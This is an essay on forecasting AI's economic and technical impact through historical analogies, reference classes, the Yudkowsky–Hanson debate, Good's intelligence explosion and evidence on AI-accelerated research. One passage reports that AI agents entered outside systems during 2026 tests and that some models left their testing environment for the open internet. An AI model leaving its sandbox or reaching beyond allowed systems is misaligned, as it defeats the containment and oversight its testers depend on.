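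In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed writing an analogy as a table with a column for each case. Similarities run across the table, and causal connections between features run down each column. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These rows match well, but the list doesn't show which features made life possible on Earth, so adding more similarities of the same sort would add little support to the argument.

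John Maynard Keynes had earlier sorted such features into known similarities, known differences, and open features, which nobody has yet checked in the target. The predicted feature is always an open one. Hesse's main demand was that the known similarities be causally connected to the predicted feature in the source, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target. She also required that the essential causes not be among the known differences. Physicists once developed the theory of heat by comparing heat to a fluid. On Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

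Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, such as its color and crooked path, and suggested that pointed metal rods would attract lightning just as they attracted electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but they had always occurred together. Bartha therefore asks for a clear connection in the source between the shared properties and the predicted one, and for no critical difference in the target. The connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical.

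A court case can resemble an earlier one in most ways but differ critically because it lacks a feature that the rule depends on. In 1932 the British House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. Another court later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover an otherwise similar case in which a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

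Extra similarity can weaken an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but life was more likely on the ancient planet because cold makes life harder.

A similarity is relevant if the shared feature helped cause the outcome in question. The wheel is almost useless for predicting how fast AI will spread, because nobody knows how fast the wheel first spread or why. We therefore can't check whether AI shares the causes.

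A weak analogy can still justify a weak conclusion. Darwin thought that the comparison with animal breeding made natural selection only very slightly probable, which was enough to make it worth investigating. When Hassabis ranks AI with fire and electricity, the comparison might similarly persuade someone to take AI seriously, but it can't supply a date or a growth rate. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) calls such broad comparisons "gestalt analogies" because they convey that something is big without identifying the technical and social properties the two cases share, and warns that policymakers may then apply an old remedy to a quite different technology.

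### Why the internet took decades, and whether AI shares the causes

The internet is a better test because we have records of why it took decades to change how people live and work. Only some of those reasons apply to AI, so the comparison gives limited support to the prediction that AI will take decades too.

| Cause of the internet's slow spread | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Homes and offices needed connections | Not for users, who already have them, but suppliers must build data centers |
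| People had to buy a computer | Mostly not, since the phone or computer they own is enough |
| There were few websites to visit | Mostly not, since a new model can help with many subjects at once |
| People had to learn what it was good for | Yes, although they can make requests in ordinary language |
| Firms had to reorganize their work | Yes |

The differences in the first few rows are critical for the prediction that most people will need decades to start using AI. That prediction has already failed in the United States, where most adults were using generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. The same differences matter much less for predictions about companies, which still have to change procedures, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The internet is therefore decent evidence that businesses will lag behind individuals, as they have so far. Hindsight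 makes such a table easier to draw up in 2026 than it would have been in 2022.

A shortage of computing power would hardly affect someone who asks a chatbot two questions a day, but it could hold back a company that wants thousands of AI agents working around the clock. Heavy use of AI may depend on building data centers, much as the early internet depended on laying cables.

The table also can't show how long AI's delay will be, because that depends on how the causes of earlier delays combined. Suppose the internet took 25 years to transform some industry, because people had to get connected and firms had to reorganize. If connecting everyone took the first 15 years and firms could reorganize only afterward, AI would skip the first stage and need about 10 years. If firms were reorganizing for all 25 years while people got connected, AI would still need about 25, even though the connections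 already exist. Anyone who predicts that AI will take decades because the internet did is assuming something close to the second case.

We don't yet know whether AI can do much of the reorganizing itself, as supporters of rapid diffusion argue. Until there is better evidence, this uncertainty should widen the range of forecasts without moving all of them to the fast end. The internet's slow spread is no evidence about how quickly AI's abilities improve, because its causes have nothing to do with that.

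### One technology in many classes

A forecaster with many past cases can skip the analysis of causes and use a base rate, which is how often something happened in a reference class of similar cases. But every case belongs to many classes. An insurer who wants to know whether a woman of fifty will live to eighty could look at survival rates for women, smokers, marathon runners or people whose parents died young. She may belong to all of these groups, and their rates differ. A narrower class contains people more like her but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only her, so it has no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

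Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They often treat it as a defect of the theory that defines probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other leading theories have the same problem. He treats probabilities as fundamentally conditional, so the woman has one chance of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs. This clarifies what the numbers mean, but the insurer still has to choose which one to use.

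AI is harder to classify than a person. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas found 55 analogies for it. According to *AI metaphor studies* (2025), he sorted them into five categories by the aspect of AI that each emphasizes. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology" as examples. Maas regards neither as strictly right or wrong, but thinks the choice can determine the shape of policy. It can also determine the forecast, since "strategic asset" suggests a comparison with nuclear weapons and "enabling technology" suggests one with electricity.

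An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the Lyndon Johnson administration's 1965 debate over Vietnam as a contest between historical analogies, including Munich and Korea.

People have placed AI in at least the following classes.

| Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | steam, electricity, computers | higher productivity after 25 to 60 years |
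| Technologies on a general list | Sempere's 50 inventions | roughly a 10% chance of a large, robust jump at some point |
| New periods of growth | farming, industry | output doubling every few weeks to every few years |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | religious and political prophecies | no new world |
| Changes in what does the designing | the origin of life, human invention | earlier trends turn out to be a hopeless guide |

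The last two rows come from an argument on the website LessWrong. A commenter, taw, wanted to dismiss forecasts of runaway AI because, by taw's count, no belief in the coming of a new world had ever proved right. Yudkowsky replied with a class that supported the opposite conclusion, made up of the origin of life and the beginning of human invention, to show how easy such classes are to produce. He calls the exchange "reference class tennis".

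### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the outside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case at hand. The outside view owes its good reputation to experiments on everyday tasks, which Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who had only given a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, as they reported having done in the past.

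Yudkowsky accepts these results and explains why the method works for them. Predicting one more essay is like drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn from it. There are many past cases, they resemble the new one about as much as they resemble each other, and much the same causes are at work every time. A forecast about self-improving AI that rests on animal brains, human hunters, farms and factories has none of these advantages, and Yudkowsky objects to citing the shopping experiments in support of it.

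Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on a mailing list in 2005. Hanson proposed collecting every past prediction of an event that the predictor said was unlike anything else. The share that came true would be a useful starting estimate for the next such prediction. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that Hanson already had a good idea of what the result would be. No list of such predictions exists, so someone would have to recall examples, and people who expect the predictions to fail will mostly remember the failures. Yudkowsky thought a proper outside view uses a class of events obvious enough that nobody has to invent it.

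*The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008), part of a longer debate, divides forecasting problems by how well people understand the causes. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they can predict each part precisely. For ordinary projects, where people are too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common, past results are the better guide. But Yudkowsky thinks that when the causes have changed, past results are also unreliable, and the best anyone can do is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions.

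His example was Moore's law, the long-running trend for computer chips to hold ever more components. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that trend. If much better minds took over the work and ran a million times as fast, he would expect progress to speed up however steady the trend had been, though he would not say by how much.

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson objected to treating comparisons as a choice between superficial resemblance and deep causes. Every comparison keeps some features and ignores others, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar texture and color, which matters for whether the hammer would look good on a wall but not for how hard it is to carry in a toolkit. The creation of machine minds will differ in detail from everything before it, but farming, industry and AI are alike by the concepts economists have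 spent decades testing to describe how innovation feeds growth.

Yudkowsky replied that to put farming and AI in one class, Hanson must already have some view about what causes growth to speed up, so his supposed outside view depends on an inside view. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people (an outside view) or from what its poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle (an inside view). The second prediction would still work if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

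That seems right, but it weakens Hanson's argument less than Yudkowsky suggests. Hanson had offered a causal view and claimed it had a better track record than "optimization" and "recursive self-improvement", which few people outside Yudkowsky's circle had used to explain anything. He also didn't treat the growth pattern as conclusive. When asked how surprising it would be if the pattern broke, he put the probability of a break between a quarter and a half.

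In 2008 Hanson expected that copying human brains into computers would probably succeed first, while Yudkowsky favored programs written by hand. Neither view of how AI would be built held up very well, because the AI of 2026 came from training models on human writing. This is a reason to distrust detailed stories about how a technology will arrive, but it doesn't settle their main disagreement, over whether a single AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and said Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

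### Limiting the freedom to choose

No formula can settle which comparison is right, because analogical reasoning has no universal formal logic, as Bartha (2020) and the philosopher John Norton agree. But some habits make it harder for forecasters to reach whatever conclusion they hoped for.

The most useful precaution is to fix the class, the measure and the starting point before looking at the results. Sempere did part of this by using a ready-made list. Defining a class in advance is difficult because the definition itself can select for success. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how soon law firms will depend on AI, and decides to study every office technology that most firms eventually adopted. This excludes the technologies that failed, so her average measures only how long adoption took for those that succeeded. She would do better to start with the products on sale in some past year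 and follow all of them.

She can also try several classes. *Model combination and adjustment*, another LessWrong post, recommends combining models instead of looking for the one correct outside view. The choice of class hardly matters if every reasonable class leads to a similar forecast, but it matters a lot for AI's effect on growth. If general-purpose technologies suggest a 2% chance of explosive growth within twenty years and past growth transitions suggest 50%, the average is 26% with equal weights, but 14% if growth transitions get only a quarter of the weight. The forecast depends mostly on the weights, and the only good argument for them is about which class shares AI's causes. Reporting the 2% and 50% estimates along with the reasons for the weights is more informative than reporting only the average.

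Several classes together may also contain less evidence than they appear to, because they share cases. Steam power counts as a general-purpose technology and as part of the Industrial Revolution, and nuclear weapons appear in both AI Impacts' sample and Sempere's. If historians were wrong about one of these cases, more than one forecast would have to change.

As another check, Yudkowsky suggests writing out the past events without the label that groups them. Hanson's argument then becomes, roughly, that animal brains grew, hunters multiplied faster, farmers faster still, and factory output grew even faster, so AI will make the economy double in weeks. It sounds weaker without the word "singularity", Hanson's name for these speed-ups. But Yudkowsky's own argument sounds no stronger when written this way: molecules began copying themselves and, billions of years later, apes began designing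 tools, so AI will upset every trend. Both arguments need a causal explanation that connects the past events to the prediction.

### A selected and comforting record

Even a careful forecaster works from a filtered record, because people mostly remember the inventions that succeeded, and remember them in the form that succeeded. Knowing that the Wright brothers' design worked, we can easily arrange earlier gliders and engines into a path leading up to it. The path looks steady and almost inevitable because we leave out the machines with flapping wings and other failures. An observer in 1900 had no way to tell which of these efforts would lead to a working airplane.

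Lists of mistaken fears have a similar flaw. The Dossier selected its nine moral panics because they came to nothing. Asbestos and leaded gasoline also had early critics, who were right. A fair list would include every serious warning about a new technology, whatever happened next.

No historian can describe a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to do it. Humanity's survival so far is evidence that technologies like those of the past seldom destroy civilizations, but people would see the same unbroken record whether the risks had been tiny or they had been lucky.

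In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) thinks people also choose parallels for comfort. When they are uncertain, they turn to history and find a story with a reassuring ending, which has more effect because nobody says it aloud. The comparison with fascism reassures people because fascism lost, and the one with the nuclear arms race because governments managed it. People mention the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, more readily than Hiroshima. Tooze warns that this habit can lead them to underestimate how new their situation is.

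The desire for comfort explains some uses of history better than others. Moschella draws comfort from the comparison with electricity, but Korinek uses it as a warning. A comforting comparison may also be correct. Knowing why someone likes an analogy doesn't tell us whether the causes at work in the past case also apply to AI, so we still need to check them.

Tooze points out that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas AI development depends on risky debt and the hope of enormous private fortunes, so a sudden halt could do great economic damage. By Bartha's test, this difference is critical for predicting whether developers would agree to stop. It doesn't affect whether a large, well-funded program can produce a sudden jump in ability, for which the atomic bomb is still a reasonable precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes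 that a failed comparison can also be instructive, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

In another post, *What times are these*, Tooze calls the range of possible answers about AI's economic effect spectacular and concludes that no one knows what it will be. He doesn't offer an alarming forecast in place of the comforting ones.

### Who has to prove what

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement about AI's future comes less from technical knowledge than from beliefs about history. Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and the others "skeptics". They say the two groups disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will outrun the obstacles to it. They think science cannot prove an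 answer to any of these questions.

Curves have misled both people who expected progress to accelerate without limit and people who expected it to level off. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of such predictions, fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. Modis admitted that the figure was only notional, and about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Neither curve accounted for the causes that would determine the outcome, such as how much energy a society can use or whether cheap phones would put people online.

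Fisher and Severini nevertheless place the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists. They argue that anyone who believes AGI is coming soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Those who call the outcome inevitable must be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini compare such certainty to faith.

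The criticism is fair when aimed at people who claim certainty, but it is less convincing against those who say only that transformation is likely, because their claim needs weaker assumptions. Exponential progress could slow into an S-shaped curve, as long as it leveled off above the point at which AI can do most work. Employers can replace staff without settling whether a machine is truly intelligent. By August 2026, the leading models were also already beginning to make original discoveries.

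Skeptics also need reasons for their predictions. Fisher and Severini, for example, cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new advance takes more effort than the last. This is good evidence that progress has become harder for human researchers. But using it to predict slow progress once AI does much of the research extends a trend past a change in its causes, as in Yudkowsky's example of Moore's law. The 13-year figure might still hold, but only if the obstacles grow as quickly as the supply of research.

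Unlike a forecast of Christmas shopping, a historical comparison about AI can change the outcome it is meant to predict if it persuades enough investors. Fisher and Severini observe that companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable will race to build it first, and that if AGI does become inevitable, this belief will be a large part of the reason.

### Can something be too new for any precedent?

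Yudkowsky's example of an event without precedent is the first molecule that copied itself. Stars had formed and burned for billions of years without passing on their characteristics to other stars, and nobody who knew only about stars could have predicted squirrels by extrapolating. But he adds that the atoms in that molecule behaved like all other atoms. An observer who understood atoms well enough could have worked out something about a self-copying molecule without any similar event to compare it with.

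Something new can lack a precedent as a whole and still have familiar parts. AI's effects will depend on companies signing contracts, courts deciding who is liable and factories producing chips, all of which have long records. There is hardly any record of AI systems doing research on their own successors. It makes sense to rely on precedent for the familiar parts and on looser causal reasoning for the unfamiliar ones. Hanson is more optimistic about predicting the unfamiliar parts, and writes in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, that economists often make insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations.

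The claim that AI is unprecedented also doesn't favor either side. If no past case is relevant, then neither the recovery of employment after earlier waves of automation nor the earlier accelerations in growth can tell us what to expect from AI. Someone who uses the claim to dismiss comparisons with electricity and then cites the Industrial Revolution is applying it selectively.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wondered how causal reasoning had fared when it conflicted with a trend and couldn't think of a past case, but AI Impacts' list of jumps contains some. In 1940 nothing in the thousand-year record of explosives pointed to the atomic bomb, but the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls used the physics of fission to work out that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium could match thousands of tons of dynamite. They greatly underestimated the amount needed, since the Hiroshima bomb contained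 about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but they were right that such a weapon would dwarf any chemical explosive. With superconductors, the accepted theory was incomplete and was as wrong as the trend about what temperatures were possible. In these cases, causal reasoning beat the trend when physicists understood the main causes. Researchers understand why training gives a model particular abilities much less well than Frisch and Peierls understood fission, so causal forecasts about AI should come with wide margins of error.

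## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier tools

The argument from the wheel and the bow depends on the premise that AI is the same kind of tool, and studying those two inventions cannot show whether it is. Any two inventions differ in some way, and even a new working principle can leave a trend unchanged, as the switch from copper cable to optical fiber did. A difference matters to a forecast only if it removes something that kept the effects of earlier tools slow, limited or easy to control. People who reject the premise usually say that AI can act without direction, that it can invent things, or that it is useful for almost anything and costs next to nothing to copy.

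### Can a tool choose its own steps?

Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known version of the first claim at Davos in January 2026. *When AI decides* (The News, 2026) quotes his example of a knife, which can cut salad or kill someone, depending on what the person holding it decides. Harari said AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (Digital Watch, 2026), a summary of the session, reports that he also credits AI with independent learning and creativity.

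Someone has to operate a wheel or a bow every time it is used, so what these tools can do depends on how many people have them and how much attention those people can pay. A court can also ask an archer why they shot an arrow. When a user gives an AI agent only a goal, the agent chooses the steps, and the user may never learn what they were.

But machines have long worked unsupervised. In 1788 James Watt's firm began fitting steam engines with a governor, a pair of spinning metal balls that rose as the engine sped up and partly closed the steam valve. A thermostat regulates temperature in a similar way. Trading programs go much further, because they buy and sell faster than anyone can follow. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $440 million.

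Bureaucracies are a better counterexample, since they can handle cases that nobody foresaw. A tax office makes thousands of decisions that no minister sees. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that people have long treated bureaucracies, nations and even markets as intelligent beings with plans of their own, and they think people are now making the same mistake about AI.

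Still, none of these examples combines all the features of an AI agent. The governor and the trading program act alone, but only within a narrow range of responses that an engineer worked out beforehand. The tax office can handle the unexpected, but its staff work slowly, need wages, and can object to an order or tell a newspaper about it. An AI agent works without staff and has some of the office's flexibility and much of the trading program's speed.

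Harari overstates the case. He says that AI can learn and change by itself, but the numbers that make up a model normally change only when its developers train it. An agent can keep notes on its work, which is a more limited kind of learning. The knife example is also about choosing a goal, while people usually give an agent its goal and let it choose only the steps.

In practice, goals and steps are hard to separate. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organizations. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, was supposed to stimulate the economy and also to help the unemployed immediately. These aims could conflict, and officials at every level had to decide how to trade one off against the other. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI will not simply replace civil servants, because there is no objective score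 for balancing such aims that a model could be trained to maximize. But their example also gives Harari some support, because anyone who carries out an instruction with conflicting aims partly decides what the aim is. A company that gives such work to an AI agent also hands over that decision, whether or not the agent makes it well.

Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* mentions that AI agents from several companies entered outside systems during tests in 2026, including OpenAI models that left their testing environment for the open internet. People had given these agents their tasks, so the episodes don't fit Harari's image of a knife that picks its own purpose, but the agents' choice of steps was enough to cause trouble.

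This difference has more to do with control than with pace, so we can't infer from it how soon AI will change the economy. Licensing drivers works because drivers control their cars. When an AI agent is in control, a law that covers only the user will miss much of what goes wrong, so developers and the companies that deploy agents need legal duties too.

### Good's argument about machines that design machines

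The claim that AI can invent matters for the pace of change, and it is older than most of the technology. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, describes a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

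Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was wrong about the date but came closer in guessing that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later machines would work, because other machines would design them.

The weak point in Good's argument is the step from "better" to "explosion", because his premises are compatible with three different outcomes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and each further gain is half the one before. The machines never stop improving, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. If every gain is 10%, there is no ceiling. If each generation also takes half as long to design as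 the previous one, the improvement becomes unlimited within a finite time.

Earlier tools also helped to build their successors. Around 1800 the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay built a lathe that could cut very regular screws. The accuracy of such a lathe depends partly on the screw that moves its cutting tool, so a workshop with a good lathe could make the parts for a better one. Computers are an even closer parallel. Engineers have used software to design chips for decades, and a chip now has billions of transistors, too many for anyone to draw by hand. Each generation of computers has therefore run the programs that helped design the next. The result was Moore's law, very fast growth at a fairly steady rate rather than an explosion.

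Earlier tools that helped make better tools did only part of the job. The lathe supplied precision, but Maudslay and his workmen still had to think of the next lathe. Design software places the transistors after engineers have decided what the chip should do. The case that AI differs in kind would be stronger than the lathe's if AI took over the parts that people kept, such as finding an approach and judging the result. It would be stronger still if the whole process got measurably faster, and strongest if each speed-up led to another despite the limited supply of chips and the time experiments take.

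AI can help improve AI, but a large gain in one part of the process can have little effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve, a Google program that uses the company's Gemini models to search for better algorithms, sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%. According to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, this shortened the training as a whole by about 1%, which implies that the calculation took up only around a twentieth of the time.

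### AI's results in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can supply the idea as well as the labor. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colors are enough for any map, they needed a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. But they worked out the method themselves, and a very patient assistant could have done the checking.

In the autumn of 2026 the division of labor was different. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the proof, which also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November, also with the help of AI.

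On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument and the company's researchers then confirmed it, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Two days later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

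The people involved chose the mathematical problem, or at least approved it, and checked the answer, but the AI found the solution, which mathematicians have always regarded as the hard part. It would be strange to describe this as a person using a tool the way a carpenter uses a saw.

It is less clear how far the results carry over to other research, because mathematics has unusually few other bottlenecks. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or permit, and a program can check it, so a model can fail many times without using many resources. In most sciences, ideas are harder to test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analyzed 15 million exchanges with Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a great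 need to check AI output, so their work had partly shifted from having ideas to testing them.

AI research falls somewhere between the two. A program can score many experiments automatically, but a large training run takes a long time and uses chips that other projects also need.

### Has AI made AI research faster?

AI companies say their own models do much of their work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, up from a few percent in early 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees said AI made them about four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks these figures probably exaggerate the gain.

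Anthropic also had its agents work on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety that people had chosen for them. Two researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined running time.

AI agents help more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents could finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer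 was 30% of their team's computing power. That is a large sacrifice in a field where computing power is scarce, though people's guesses about what they would trade are not very reliable.

None of these numbers shows that better AI is arriving sooner. Google DeepMind looked for such a speed-up, but its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the evidence behind this finding. AI wrote over 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. In a survey, 12 senior staff said people were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

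DeepMind also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 points a month after. The 30% increase in speed was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, said that self-improvement is driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He gave no figure for its contribution. According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he also said that many of the gains came from investments made six or seven months earlier and that there had been no big sudden change.

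The two statements conflict less than they seem to. "No significant acceleration" means the company could not distinguish a speed-up from chance, and with only about six months of data it could easily have missed a real speed-up of 30%. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after the release of Neon, a newer model than the one in the report. But he is defending roughly $205 billion of spending this year, which gives him a reason to describe progress as self-reinforcing, so without numbers his remarks add little to the October finding.

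The strongest evidence for a real acceleration comes from an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which measures AI by the length of software tasks and had unusually deep access to the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase.

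The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. Someone looking only at the released models could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. With the internal models included, the pace itself appears to have changed. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't examine the evidence on whether the pace will keep rising.

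A test by Epoch AI suggests that AI still does some parts of research badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

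Research takes more than one skill, so models can settle a famous conjecture and still be unable to write a satisfactory report for a small research group. A conjecture states precisely what would count as success. Epoch's staff have to decide which result is worth reporting, and no proof checker can detect that a model has buried the most interesting one. Good avoided this problem by defining a machine that is better than people at everything. The models of late 2026 are far better than nearly everyone at some intellectual work and worse than a competent employee at other work, so people still do the steps that AI does badly.

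AI can therefore already be said to build its successors more than the lathe did, because it contributes ideas as well as precision. Doubling the pace at one company would be a very large effect for any research tool, but it would not yet be Good's explosion, which requires the pace to keep increasing. In the autumn, the firm Gladstone AI questioned specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months.

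### Abilities that can spread as a file

A trained AI model can help with many kinds of work, and its developers can copy it in minutes because it is a file of numbers. A better plow doesn't help with weaving, and a village that wants ten more plows has to make each one. Human skill is more flexible than a plow but even harder to reproduce, since each new surgeon needs more than a decade of training. When developers improve a model, a translator in Lima and a programmer in Oslo can both have the better version on the same day.

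According to *After AGI* in the newsletter sensemaker, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* examines what happens when developers can copy digital minds, speed them up, pause them and let them share experience directly. Mentat, a site that summarizes AI papers, notes that the report is a position paper, not an experiment. Today, what one copy of a model works out in a conversation reaches the others only if somebody stores it or uses it in training.

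General use and cheap copying both existed before AI. Writing is the oldest example. The same alphabet can record a law, a recipe or a love poem, and a scribe can copy any of them without understanding it. Printing made the copies cheap. Ordinary software is closer still to AI, since a computer can run any program and a company can send an update to millions of phones overnight.

Copying an AI model differs from copying a book or earlier software because it spreads the ability to do thousands of tasks, including many that the model's developers never thought about. People who own a surgery textbook still have to study it and practice before they can operate. Earlier software could do a task without users learning how to do it themselves, but programmers had to spell out the rules for each task.

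A trained AI model is a file that is cheap to copy but expensive to run. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. At the median rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000. A million copies of a skilled model are therefore of little use without the data centers to run them.

Copying can also spread a fault to millions of machines in a day, which could not happen with a tool like the plow. If one bank clerk misunderstands a rule, a colleague may notice, but if every bank uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

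Because AI software can be copied instantly, it does not have to be installed in one building after another. Organizations still have to change how they work to use it, however, and Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize that this is slow.

### The case for grouping AI with print and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, *Science*, 2025) is the most serious attempt to place AI in an existing category. It rejects both the comparison with steam and electricity and the idea that today's models are early versions of an intelligent agent.

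Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Writing, printing and sound recording did this, and large models do it too, because they let people draw on what millions of others have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

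Social technologies coordinate people by compressing what they know. The price of copper reflects mines, strikes and new factories all over the world, but a buyer needs to know only the price. Election results and government statistics are also summaries of this kind. Leaving out most details makes these summaries useful, but it also causes trouble. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues describe a large model as another such summary, made from human culture, that people can query and rearrange.

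Farrell and colleagues say that this classification implies a larger potential impact for AI, because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The classification therefore gives little support to David Moschella and others who defend the gradual view.

It also raises questions that the debate about superintelligence tends to neglect. Farrell and Shalizi describe the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where dealers sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse until it barely qualified for the higher grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to fight a system that looked purely technical. AI models involve similar choices about what to treat as alike. Because training aims at good results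 on average, models tend to do worst in unusual cases, and the people affected may not know why.

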